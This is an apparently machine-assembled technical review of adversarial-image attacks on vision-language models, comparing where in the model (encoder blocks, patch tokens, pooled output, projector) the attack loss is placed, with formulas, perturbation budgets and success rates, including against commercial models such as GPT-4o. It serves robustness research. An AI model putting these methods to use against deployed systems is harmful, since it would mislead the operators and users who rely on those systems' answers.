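# Which stage of a vision-language model to attack so that adversarial images transfer to other models

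## How an image passes through a vision-language model, and where a loss can be placed

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. Most have three parts: a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors; a projector, which turns those vectors into inputs for the language model; and the language model, which writes the answer. An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small, calculated change to its pixels, usually too faint to notice, that makes the model answer wrongly. Anyone with a model's weights can calculate such a change for that model. Sometimes the image also misleads a second model whose gradients the attacker never used. Researchers call this transfer. Because of it, keeping a model's weights secret does not by itself protect the model.

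To calculate the change, an attacker needs a loss, a number that measures how far the attack is from its goal, and must decide where inside the open model to compute it. Published attacks use different points. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places the loss on the encoder's vectors for the separate regions of the image. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) spreads it over several depths of the encoder, and *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the projector. All three papers report that their choice beats the alternatives they tried. To compare those results, readers need to know what the vectors at each point contain and which of them the language model receives.

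### From pixels to the pooled output

Attack studies often use OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the image encoder in LLaVA, a widely copied open vision-language model. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, "L" for large, and 14 is the width in pixels of the squares the encoder cuts the image into. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, this version has 24 blocks (transformer layers, each made of attention and a feed-forward network) and works with vectors of 1,024 numbers.

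A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. The encoder cuts it into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 squares and maps each square to a vector, its patch token. It adds one more vector, the class token, and passes all 257 through 24 blocks. In each block, the attention step mixes information between the vectors, and the feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. Every block outputs a description of the whole image with the same shape, 257 × 1,024, so an attacker could attach a loss after any block.

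CLIP itself needs only the class token from the last block. *LaViP* (2023) describes how a linear map projects that token into a space shared by images and text. The result is the pooled output, a vector of 768 numbers. OpenAI trained the image encoder together with a text encoder on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity of each true pair (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) and lowered that of the false pairs in the batch. As a result, one can compare the pooled output directly with a sentence.

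*GalLoP* (2024) points out that CLIP's patch tokens are of low quality after the last block, since only the class token receives a training signal there. This is because the class token in block 24 attends to the patch tokens output by block 23, so block 24's own updates to the patch tokens never reach the pooled output. A loss on the pooled output and a loss on the final patch tokens therefore act on partly separate computations, even within one encoder.

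SigLIP, Google's successor to CLIP, differs in its training loss and its pooling. CLIP's loss normalises similarities over the whole batch, whereas SigLIP's treats each image-text pair as a separate binary classification (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*). SigLIP also has no class token. After the last block, it uses a learned query vector to assign an attention weight to each patch token, sums the tokens with those weights, and passes the sum through a small network to produce the pooled output (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026, *No Hard Negatives Required*). The final patch tokens therefore feed the pooled output directly.

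*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps that design and also trains a captioning decoder on the un-pooled patch tokens. In the last fifth of training, it adds a loss that makes the encoder predict the features of masked patches. An encoder trained this way should not have the weakness that *GalLoP* describes in CLIP's last patch tokens.

EVA-CLIP is closer to CLIP. It keeps the class token and the contrastive training on image-caption pairs, but its developers started from a transformer already trained to reconstruct CLIP's features for masked patches. Its weights and vector space still differ from CLIP's. Encoders can also differ in output size. At the base size with 16-pixel patches, *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP* (2026) lists a pooled output of 512 numbers for CLIP and 768 for SigLIP. An attacker therefore can't reuse one encoder's target vector with another, and any attack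 that transfers between them does so through the image.

### What the language model receives

The first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), multiplied CLIP's patch tokens by one trained matrix to produce vectors the same size as the language model's word embeddings. On a science question set, patch tokens from CLIP's second-to-last block gave 90.92% accuracy and those from the last block gave 89.96%. Liu and colleagues guessed that the last block favours global, abstract properties over local detail. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and used CLIP at 336 pixels (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024), which gives 576 patches. The projected patch tokens join the embedded words of the question in one sequence (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024), and each layer of the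 language model updates the whole sequence. The model uses these updated vectors, called hidden states, to compute the probability of each word of its answer. LLaVA's language model never receives the pooled output, the one vector that CLIP's training matched to captions.

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower connection between the encoder and the language model. Its Q-Former, a small transformer, has 32 learned query vectors that gather information from the encoder's features by cross-attention. A linear layer then converts the 32 outputs to the language model's size, and they are placed before the text as what *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls prefix tokens. With ViT-L/14, the Q-Former would reduce 257 × 1,024 numbers to 32 × 768, less than a tenth as many. Most attack studies use BLIP-2 versions with the larger EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14. Li and colleagues, too, dropped the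 encoder's last block because the one before it worked slightly better.

| Vectors | CLIP at 224 pixels | CLIP at 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| After each block, with class token | 257 × 1,024 | 577 × 1,024 |
| Patch tokens alone | 256 × 1,024 | 576 × 1,024 |
| Pooled output | 768 | 768 |
| After the Q-Former (BLIP-2 with ViT-L/14) | 32 × 768 | – |
| After the projector (LLaVA-1.5, 7B version) | – | 576 × 4,096 |

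UniDiffuser, which older studies often attacked, does not fit the three-part scheme. It is a diffusion model that generates both captions and images, and it conditions on features from CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller encoder with coarser patches.

Newer models have moved away from CLIP. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 at 512 pixels fourth and CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels thirty-sixth, though the difference in resolution must explain part of the gap. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP 2. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a two-layer network merges each 2 × 2 group of patch features into one token for the language model. The model also takes features from three levels of the encoder, passes each through its own merger, and adds the results to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers.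 Its developers call this DeepStack, after an earlier design that instead fed in features from higher-resolution crops of the image, all taken from a single CLIP layer.

Other models besides Qwen3-VL also pass intermediate encoder features to the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) lists IBM's Granite Vision 4.1 and the Qwen3-VL-based Cosmos3 models. However, the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) found that DeepStack sped up training without a meaningful gain on benchmarks, and the model's developers left it out.

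In these models, an attack on an intermediate block can reach the language model directly, which it cannot do in LLaVA. It is less clear how much this matters. Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph and supplied the edited version at only some of the entry points. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, editing the features at the language model's input changed 65–74% of the answers about the object's colour, while editing only the deeper entries changed none. But in a test on the direction of stripes, conflicting features at the deeper entries switched 20% of the 32B model's answers when the main input was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred. None of these edits were adversarial. An adversarial change disturbs every entry at once, which may be closer to the blurred case.

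### The general form of the attack

Write x for the clean image, δ for the change, and h(x) for the vectors that the open model produces at the chosen stage. An untargeted attack, which only has to make the model lose the true content, pushes these vectors away from their original position:

maximise D( h(x + δ), h(x) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A targeted attack, which has to make the model report chosen content, pulls them towards a target h\*:

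minimise D( h(x + δ), h\* ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

D is a distance, most often one minus the cosine similarity. The condition on the right limits the change in each pixel value to the budget ε. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. Losses of this form are called feature losses because they use only internal vectors. An output loss uses the model's answer instead. If p is the probability the model assigns to the words of an answer, an untargeted attack raises −log p for the correct answer, and a targeted attack lowers it for the answer the attacker has chosen.

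The stage also limits what the target can be. At the pooled output, h\* can be the embedding of a sentence, since images and text share that space. Patch tokens have no ready counterpart in text, so the attacker needs a reference picture that shows the target content. Wang and colleagues generate several with a text-to-image model. With an output loss, the target is the text the attacker wants the model to produce.

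Nearly all the studies solve these problems by projected gradient descent or a close variant. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel value a fixed small step in the direction that helps the attack, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Mei and colleagues take 100 steps of 1/255 each, and Cao and colleagues take 200 with a variant that carries momentum from step to step. An untargeted feature attack has to start from a slightly randomised image, because at the clean image the two sets of vectors are identical and the gradient is zero.

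### Surrogates, victims and measures

The surrogate is the open model the attacker uses to compute the image. The victim is the model that receives the image and whose answers the researchers score. A test is encoder-matched if the surrogate and victim contain the same pretrained vision encoder, and cross-encoder if they contain different ones. This distinction is easy to miss because studies use other labels. Cao and colleagues call their setting black-box, even though they use each open victim's own pretrained encoder as the surrogate. Mei and colleagues call the same approach gray-box.

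A long list of victim models may also include only a few different encoders. In Wang and colleagues' overview, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all contain EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, while LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT contain CLIP ViT-L/14 at two resolutions. The distinction between the two tests is less clear with recent models. The first LLaVA and BLIP-2 kept their encoders frozen, so a public copy of the encoder matches the one inside the model exactly. The Qwen team continued training SigLIP 2 with the rest of Qwen3-VL, so the public SigLIP 2 is related to that model's encoder but not identical to it.

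Studies of untargeted attacks on captioning usually report a CIDEr score, which measures how closely a generated caption matches several human captions of the same picture. It compares the short word sequences they share and gives rare sequences more weight. Studies multiply the score by 100, and good captions can score above 100. In Mei and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 115.5 on clean photographs and 3.7 after an encoder-matched attack with a budget of 8/255. Images computed on the same CLIP encoder with twice the budget lower the score of Qwen-VL, which has a different encoder, only from 138.5 to 131.2. A low CIDEr score shows that the caption no longer fits the picture, but not what the model wrote instead.

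For targeted attacks, many papers report a CLIP score, which in this literature means the similarity between the victim's caption and the target text, as measured by CLIP's text encoders. The comparison uses only text, so the adversarial image cannot mislead the measuring model. A score means little without a baseline from clean images, which already score 0.45 on BLIP-2 and 0.31 on MiniGPT-4 in Wang and colleagues' experiments, even though their captions have nothing to do with the target.

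The attack success rate is the share of images on which the attack reaches its stated goal, so it depends on who judges success and by what rule. Wang and colleagues use GPT-4 to judge the answers and report two rates, one for answers that only need to be wrong and one for answers that must match the target. For an earlier method called Chain-of-Attack, tested on LLaVA, the two rates are 88.9% and 42.4%. Rates also differ between papers, so comparisons between stages are safest within one study. On LLaVA-NeXT, the same method matches the target on 10.6% of images in Wang and colleagues' tests and on 28.9% in those of Cao and colleagues, although both used the same budget and a GPT-4 judge. Cao and colleagues ran twice as many steps, and using the victim's own encoder as the surrogate may have helped as well.

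### Five candidate stages

In the order in which the image reaches them, an attacker can place the loss at:

- The intermediate blocks of the encoder. A loss on the final layer alone may fit peculiarities of the surrogate, and features from the middle of the network may have more in common from one encoder to the next. Models such as Qwen3-VL also pass some of them on directly.
- The patch tokens at or near the encoder's end. LLaVA and its many relatives hand exactly these vectors to the projector, so a change here does not have to take a detour.
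- The pooled output. Encoders of the CLIP type all learn to match this vector to captions, which gives different encoders a common goal, and the attacker can state the target as a sentence.
- The projector. Its output is the last form the image takes before the language model, and a Q-Former has already condensed it to what is relevant for text.
- The language model's hidden states and answers. A loss on the answer measures the very thing on which researchers score the victim, at the price of running the whole model at every step and of tying the image to a particular question.

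## The case for the encoder's pooled output

Most transfer attacks on vision-language models have computed their loss on the encoder's pooled output. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), which introduced FOA-Attack, describes the usual practice as matching the global features of two images, often their class tokens, and argues that this neglects the patch tokens. There are still good arguments for the practice.

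Training matches the pooled output to captions, so a large change in this vector usually corresponds to a change in what the picture shows, whereas a large change in one patch token may correspond to nothing a caption would mention. Depicted content is also what encoders trained on different data most plausibly have in common. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) starts from the same idea, that these models all have to identify the main objects in an image, whatever their data and training method.

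The pooled output is also easier to use with several surrogate encoders because it is a single vector. At 224 pixels, an encoder with 32-pixel patches has 49 patch tokens, one with 16-pixel patches has 196, and one with 14-pixel patches has 256. To match patch tokens, an attacker must decide, separately for each grid, which patch of the photograph should imitate which patch of the target picture. Pooled outputs give one cosine similarity per encoder, which the attacker can average over the surrogates. Even methods that add a patch-token loss tend to keep the pooled one. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) keeps it because it supplies "a stable semantic direction" for the attack.

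### AttackVLM: a sentence or a picture as the target

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, set the pattern with an attack known as AttackVLM. Write f for the surrogate's image encoder, g for its text encoder, t for the target sentence and G for a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion. They tried two losses. MF-it matches the image to the text:

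maximise f(x + δ) · g(t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

MF-ii first turns the sentence into a picture and then matches image to image:

maximise f(x + δ) · f(G(t)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For vectors of length one, the product is the cosine similarity. Zhao, Pang and colleagues had reason to doubt MF-it, although it seems the natural choice when the attacker wants the victim to write t. Earlier research suggested that vision-language models can treat a sentence as a bag of words, which would make image-text similarity an unreliable objective.

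The experiments paired each ImageNet photograph with a random MS-COCO caption and ran 100 attack steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Computing one image took less than a second. On the surrogate itself, MF-it raised similarity to the target sentence much more than MF-ii did. With CLIP ViT-B/32, an unrelated photograph had a similarity of 0.142 to the sentence, and a picture generated from the sentence had 0.313. MF-ii raised the photograph's similarity to 0.302, close to that of the generated picture, while MF-it raised it to 0.570.

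On other models the order reversed, and MF-ii scored higher than MF-it. The CLIP score of UniDiffuser's captions rose from 0.402 on clean images to 0.656 with MF-it and 0.700 with MF-ii. For MiniGPT-4 the three figures were 0.417, 0.443 and 0.522. Zhao, Pang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and the surrogate scores support that explanation. If an adversarial image matches a sentence nearly twice as well as a real picture of what the sentence describes, much of that match must come from quirks of the surrogate encoder that other encoders may not share.

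MF-it and MF-ii barely changed LLaVA's score, which rose from 0.388 on clean images to 0.397 and 0.400 respectively. In the same study, repeatedly querying LLaVA and adjusting the image according to its answers then raised the score to 0.542 within the same budget. LLaVA was therefore vulnerable to changes of that size, but the images made using the surrogate's pooled output failed to transfer to it.

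### Chain of Attack: both targets at once

Xie, Bie and colleagues, in *Chain of Attack*, use the sentence and the picture together. They represent every image by a weighted sum of two pooled vectors, its own and that of a caption describing it:

F = α · f(image) + (1 − α) · g(caption)

The target has such a vector, made from the target sentence and a picture generated from it. So does the clean photograph. The adversarial image gets a new one at every step, because a separate captioning model describes it afresh each time. The loss then pulls the adversarial vector towards the target's and pushes it away from the clean one's:

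maximise sim(F_adv, F_target) − β · sim(F_adv, F_clean)

A margin term, omitted here, sets how far apart the two similarities should be. A caption consists of discrete words, so the gradient can reach the pixels only through the image half of F. The caption changes the reference point used to compute each step's direction. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the caption changes from a bird in a park to a baseball player catching a ball, and finally to two boys playing baseball on a field.

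Their surrogate was CLIP ViT-B/16 and the budget again 8/255. GPT-4 judged whether the victim's answer matched the target:

| Victim | MF-it | MF-ii | Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 69.3% | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| SmallCap | 22.1% | 47.1% | 56.8% |
| UniDiffuser | 80.2% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 3.0% | 2.6% | 14.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.7% | 3.6% | 12.3% |

In an ablation on UniDiffuser, MF-ii alone had a success rate of 90.0%. Mixing in the text vectors raised it to 90.6%, then re-captioning at each step raised it to 91.7%, and finally pushing away from the clean image raised it to 94.2%, the largest of the three gains.

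The attack again had little effect on LLaVA. Raising the budget to 32/255, four times the usual limit, increased the CLIP score on the 7B model only from 48.7 to 49.3 (on a scale of 100), compared with 44.6 for clean images. Xie and colleagues conclude that models with more parameters are harder to attack, but their own results give little support for this within the LLaVA family, where doubling the size made a difference of about two points. Wang and colleagues measured 42.4% for the same method on LLaVA, which suggests that the set-up also matters a good deal.

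### M-Attack: local detail through the input

Li, Zhao and colleagues first examined adversarial images that had not transferred to commercial models. They found that the changes were spread almost evenly over the picture, like noise, with no recognisable detail. Some of the victim models' answers were also vague, describing something "blurry" or "abstract". Their method, M-Attack, keeps the loss on the pooled output and changes the encoder's input.

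At each step, the attacker takes a random crop covering between half and all of the current adversarial image, enlarges it to full size and passes it through the surrogate. The attacker then compares the pooled output with that of the target picture, which may be whole or cropped in the same way. The similarity is an average over three CLIP encoders with patches of 32, 16 and 14 pixels. The attacker uses its gradient to change only the pixels inside the crop, within the budget.

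To satisfy the loss, every sufficiently large piece of the picture must therefore resemble the target by itself. The target's features have to appear locally and repeatedly, rather than as a single pattern stretched across the whole picture. The crops also overlap. A square crop with at least half the picture's area has sides at least 71% as long as the picture's, so a central region covering about 17% of the picture lies inside every such crop. Changes made there for one crop have to suit all the others. As expected, heat maps in the paper show the perturbation concentrated in the centre.

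Cropping the adversarial image was essential, while cropping the target made little difference. Rotation and translation, which also cut off part of the picture, worked fairly well as substitutes, but colour changes did not. Crops of 10–40% of the area, small enough that two crops may not overlap, did much worse than crops of 50–100%, with an average score over three commercial models of 0.40 compared with 0.66.

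Of all the variants, matching whole image to whole image produced the highest similarity between the finished adversarial image and the target, but the lowest transfer. MF-it had shown a similar pattern. An attack can therefore transfer worse even when it achieves a better value of the surrogate's loss, so the weak early results are not by themselves evidence against attacking the pooled output. They may reflect how easily an attacker can satisfy a loss on one vector in a way that works for only one encoder. M-Attack makes that harder, and its reported success rate on GPT-4o was 95%, compared with 2% for AttackVLM.

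Cropping also makes the sentence useful again as a target. Huang, Luo and colleagues, in *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, added a text loss to M-Attack, reasoning that a generated picture brings in details nobody asked for, such as a skyline behind the luggage cart that the sentence mentions. They computed one gradient towards the picture, u_img, and one towards the sentence, u_text, and mixed them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The mixture did better than either alone. But the two increasingly worked against each other: they pointed in opposing directions for 15.5% of 200 images at the first step and for 83.5% at the second-to-last. Whenever that happens, Huang and colleagues remove the opposing part of the picture's gradient before mixing:

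u_img ← u_img − (u_img · u_text / ‖u_text‖²) · u_text

The remaining component is perpendicular to the text gradient, so the step can no longer undo progress towards the sentence. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with the picture alone, 92% with the plain mixture and 96% with the corrected mixture. The complete method also outperformed M-Attack without a text loss on BLIP-2 (82% against 80%) and on LLaVA-13B (90% against 84%). The correction requires images and sentences to share one space, and they do not share one at the other candidate stages.

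### Why overlapping crops disagree

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), who invented M-Attack, report a weakness in it in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They compared the gradients of successive crops on the pixels the crops shared. The cosine similarity was close to zero, even though the pixels were the same and the goal was nearly the same, so each step pushed the shared pixels in a direction almost unrelated to the previous one.

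To isolate the cause, Zhao, Li and colleagues held the target fixed and varied only the crop of the adversarial image. The similarity still fell below 0.1 once the overlap (the shared area divided by the area that the two crops cover together) dropped under 0.8. They trace this to the vision transformer's fixed grid of patches. If the picture shifts by even a few pixels, each patch contains different pixels, so its token changes, and so do the attention weights between all the tokens. The gradients also spike sharply in some patches, so two similar patterns that are slightly misaligned hardly overlap. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network without such a grid, kept a consistent gradient pattern when crops overlapped widely.

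Cropping the target image adds a second problem, because each new crop changes what the adversarial image is optimized to match, whereas a new crop of the adversarial image gives another view of the image being changed. M-Attack treats both kinds of crop alike, so the direction of the update changes for two reasons at once.

The revised method, M-Attack-V2, is mainly a way of averaging out this noise. It computes gradients for K crops, normally ten, and uses their mean. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ the average correlation between the crop-specific deviations, the variance of the mean is at most

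σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

The first term shrinks as K grows, and the second is small when the deviations are nearly uncorrelated. By a rough calculation, if two single-crop gradients of equal length have a cosine of c, two averages over K separate crops have a cosine of about Kc/(1 + (K − 1)c). With ten crops, a barely detectable cosine of 0.02 rises to 0.17. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured a rise from nearly zero to about 0.2 in the cosine between gradients at successive steps.

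For the target, the new version replaces the drastic crops with mild ones and adds two auxiliary images, retrieved from MS-COCO because their pooled outputs are close to the target's. This varies the target while keeping it stable. Momentum carries over gradients from earlier steps, so earlier crops still influence the update. In the step-budget tests, the new version with 100 steps did better than the old one with 500 on all six commercial models. In the ablation, which used two models, removing the multi-crop average lowered success by 14 and 11 points. Removing momentum lowered it by 12 points on one model and made no difference on the other.

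These findings qualify one of the arguments for the pooled output. The vector has the same form whatever the patch grid, but its gradient passes through the grid on the way to the pixels, so the adversarial image still depends on the grid. When Zhao, Li and colleagues computed images on a ViT-B/32 from the CLIP family, the images scored 0.58 for similarity to the target on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, 0.53 on ViT-B/16 and only 0.31 on ViT-L/14. ViT-L/14 is also a larger model, so the drop can't be attributed to patch width alone. Still, the researchers chose their four surrogates to cover patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels because of this dependence on the grid. A loss on patch tokens would have the same problem, since its gradient passes through the same grid.

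### The objection from LLaVA

A more basic problem is that LLaVA and its relatives never use the pooled output. LLaVA-1.5's projector receives patch tokens from the encoder's second-to-last block, 589,824 numbers in all, and matching the pooled output's 768 numbers constrains them very little. In principle, the pooled output could match the target while the patch tokens still represented the original photograph. AttackVLM's near-zero results on LLaVA look like an example of this.

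The pooled output and the patch tokens that LLaVA reads share almost the whole encoder. The class token starts out as the same learned vector for every image, so information about the pixels can reach it only through the patch tokens. In the last block, it attends to the same patch tokens that LLaVA reads. Any change to the image that alters the pooled output must therefore also alter patch tokens somewhere in the encoder.

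The class token and the patch tokens pass through the same encoder blocks, so an attack on the pooled output can also affect the patch tokens. However, the class token can pick up a disturbance in an early block and carry it to the end, while later blocks weaken it in the patch tokens. Even patch tokens that remain disturbed may not depict the target, so experiments are needed to show whether enough of the target's content reaches them.

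Huang and colleagues ran the most useful experiment so far, testing several attacks on LLaVA-13B with a budget of 16/255. AttackVLM succeeded on 6–8% of images, depending on the surrogate. M-Attack, which also computes its loss only on the pooled output, succeeded on 84%. None of its three surrogates was the ViT-L/14 that LLaVA contains, so the attack had to transfer between encoders. The threshold for success was low, since an answer counted if the judging model rated its similarity to the target above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the CLIP score also rose, from about 47 to 72. Evidently, an attack on the pooled output can transfer to LLaVA even though LLaVA does not use that output. The result also makes Xie and colleagues' appeal to model size look doubtful.

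The comparison does not show which change was responsible, because M-Attack used three surrogates at once and AttackVLM used one. Li, Zhao and colleagues' ablation on commercial models suggests that the crops were responsible for at least a large part of the difference, since whole-image matching failed on most images there. That would also fit the reply, because if every large crop has to produce the target's pooled output, it is much harder for the patch tokens to still represent the original scene. None of these studies measured how far LLaVA's patch tokens had moved.

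A direct loss on the patch tokens may do better still, but Mei and colleagues' evidence for this comes mainly from encoder-matched tests. The advantage looks smaller on commercial models, whose encoders are unknown. FOA-Attack adds patch tokens to the pooled loss, and in Zhao, Li and colleagues' test on 1,000 image pairs, its success rate ranged from 8 points below M-Attack's to 8 points above it across five commercial models. M-Attack-V2 kept the pooled output and gained 10 to 29 points over M-Attack, though part of that gain may come from its different set of surrogates.

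## The case for the patch tokens

LLaVA and its relatives take nothing from the encoder except patch tokens, so these vectors are an obvious place for the loss. VEAttack, the method of Mei and colleagues, is the simplest attack of this kind. If Z(x) is the matrix of patch tokens for an image x, with one row per patch, the attack solves

minimise cos( Z(x + δ), Z(x) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The loss uses no caption, question or target picture, and no part of the victim model except its encoder, so the same adversarial image can be used for every task. The main tests use perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, well below M-Attack's 16/255. Mei and colleagues support the choice of patch tokens with two propositions and a set of ablations, and the ablations are the better evidence.

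### Does the change survive the projector?

The first proposition concerns the step from the encoder to the language model. It treats the projector as a single matrix W, as in the first LLaVA. If the attack changes the patch tokens by ΔZ, the projector's output changes by ΔZ·W, and

‖ΔZ·W‖F ≥ σmin(W) · ‖ΔZ‖F

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The smallest singular value, σmin, is the smallest factor by which W can scale a vector's length. Mei and colleagues measured it at about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a change of size 10 in the patch tokens would reach the language model with size at least 5.97. A positive minimum is possible because W maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and need not discard any information. A Q-Former returns far fewer numbers than it receives, so no such guarantee can hold for it.

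But the projector in LLaVA-1.5, the model in the tests, has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. This function maps strongly negative inputs to almost zero, so a change that only makes them more negative would disappear there. The smallest singular value of one matrix doesn't account for such losses. A change is unlikely to fall entirely on these inputs, though, and Mei and colleagues found that the change in the projector's output grew along with the change in the patch tokens as they raised the budget. Changes to the patch tokens therefore probably do survive LLaVA-1.5's projector, but this is a weak conclusion because it applies to any change, including noise that leaves the model's answer as it was.

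### The ratio of 3 to √n

The second proposition compares an attack on the class token, which disturbs the patch tokens only as a side effect, with an attack on the patch tokens themselves. If both displace their own target by the same amount, then

‖change in projector output, class-token attack‖ / ‖change in projector output, patch-token attack‖ ≤ (3 + ε_V) / √n

Here n is the number of patches, and ε_V is a small correction unrelated to the budget. CLIP ViT-L/14 has 256 patches at 224 pixels, so √n = 16 and the ratio is 3/16, or about 0.19. On this account, an attack on the class token causes less than a fifth of the disturbance. At 336 pixels, with 576 patches, the ratio falls to 0.125.

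The proof traces a displacement of size Δ in the class token backwards through one attention layer, then forwards to the patch tokens. It assumes that every token attends about equally to all n + 1 tokens, so each attention weight is roughly 1/(n + 1). It also assumes that the value matrix, which transforms the vectors before attention mixes them, stretches no vector by more than a factor σ_V close to 1.

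On the way back, nearly all of the displacement lands on the class token's own input, because a residual connection adds that input directly to the output. Each patch token's input receives only about σ_V·Δ/(n + 1). On the way forward, each patch token then collects three contributions:

- σ_V·Δ/(n + 1) from the class token;
- about σ_V²·Δ/(n + 1) from all the patch tokens together;
- σ_V·Δ/(n + 1) that was already in its own input.

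With σ_V = 1, these add up to 3Δ/(n + 1) per patch token. The combined size over n tokens is √n times as large, or roughly 3Δ/√n.

The constant is slightly too low. Mei and colleagues measured σ_V = 1.23 in the encoder's last layer, which gives a constant of 2 × 1.23 + 1.23² = 3.97, so the ratio for 256 patches should be about 0.25. The correction makes little difference to the argument, which depends more on other steps.

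The proof assumes that the 256 patch tokens have the same total displacement as the single class token, so each patch token moves only a sixteenth as far. A real attacker has a fixed pixel budget, and only experiments can show how far that budget can move either target. If it could move every patch token as far as it moves the class token, the same reasoning would give a ratio of about 3/256, or 1%. Attacks on the class token would then be almost harmless to LLaVA, but in practice they do more harm than that.

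The proof's restriction to a single layer is another problem. It lets the attacker displace the class token at the layer's input, but changing the pixels cannot do this in the encoder's first block. Mei and colleagues extend the result to deeper encoders by applying the argument to the last layer and assuming that earlier layers preserve the size of the displacement. This does not account for what happens in the earlier blocks, where any change to the class token must begin as a change to patch tokens.

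The last step also compares two lower bounds. It multiplies both displacements by σmin and cancels the factor, although W may stretch one displacement much more than the other. A valid bound on the ratio of the stretched displacements would include W's largest singular value divided by its smallest. If that quotient exceeded 16/3 (about 5.3), the bound would no longer rule out the class-token attack having the larger effect on the projector's output.

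The proposition is best read as a rough explanation of why a disturbance in one token may have only a small effect on each of many others. Mei and colleagues' measurements agree with the direction it predicts. At every budget they tried, attacks on the class token changed both the patch tokens and the projector's output much less than attacks on the patch tokens did.

### The ablations on LLaVA

The direct comparison of targets uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a cosine loss for every target and a perturbation budget of 2/255. VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, using questions about whether a given object is present.

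| Loss placed on | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (accuracy) | POPE (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Class token | 43.6 | 56.0 | 69.4 |
| Class token and patch tokens | 22.0 | 46.4 | 59.2 |
| Patch tokens | 10.8 | 42.9 | 47.5 |

Attacking the patch tokens works best on all three tasks. Adding the class token to the loss weakens the attack, presumably because part of a very small perturbation budget then goes to changing a vector that LLaVA doesn't use. At 4/255 the order is the same but the gap is narrower, with caption scores of 25.5 for the class token, 10.5 for both and 7.1 for the patch tokens.

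These tests are untargeted, meaning any wrong answer counts as a success, and the attacker has the victim's own encoder. They show which vectors to disturb in that setting, but the same method is much less effective on victims with other encoders.

The advantage also depends on how the attacker measures distance. Mei and colleagues tried replacing the cosine on the same model's patch tokens with Euclidean distance and with the Kullback–Leibler (K-L) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

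| Loss on the patch tokens | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| K-L divergence | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4 | 33.2 |
| Cosine similarity | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 |

The paper describes cosine loss as best on every dataset and budget, but K-L did better on VQAv2 at 4/255. The Euclidean results are a bigger problem for the theory, because with Euclidean distance the class token is the better target. Elsewhere in the paper, a Euclidean loss on the class token lowers the caption score to 25.2 at 4/255, while the same kind of loss on the patch tokens lowers it only to 39.6.

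Both propositions measure changes by the Frobenius norm, and maximising Euclidean distance over the patch tokens means maximising that norm. If only the size of the change mattered, the Euclidean loss should have been the strongest of the three. Mei and colleagues suggest that the Euclidean loss concentrates the change on a few dimensions to which the projector is less sensitive, while the cosine loss changes the direction of the features as a whole. A simpler reason may also be that Euclidean distance puts no limit on how much each token can contribute, so a few very large displacements can account for most of the loss. They cannot if the attacker averages the cosine over n tokens, because each token can then contribute at most 2/n.

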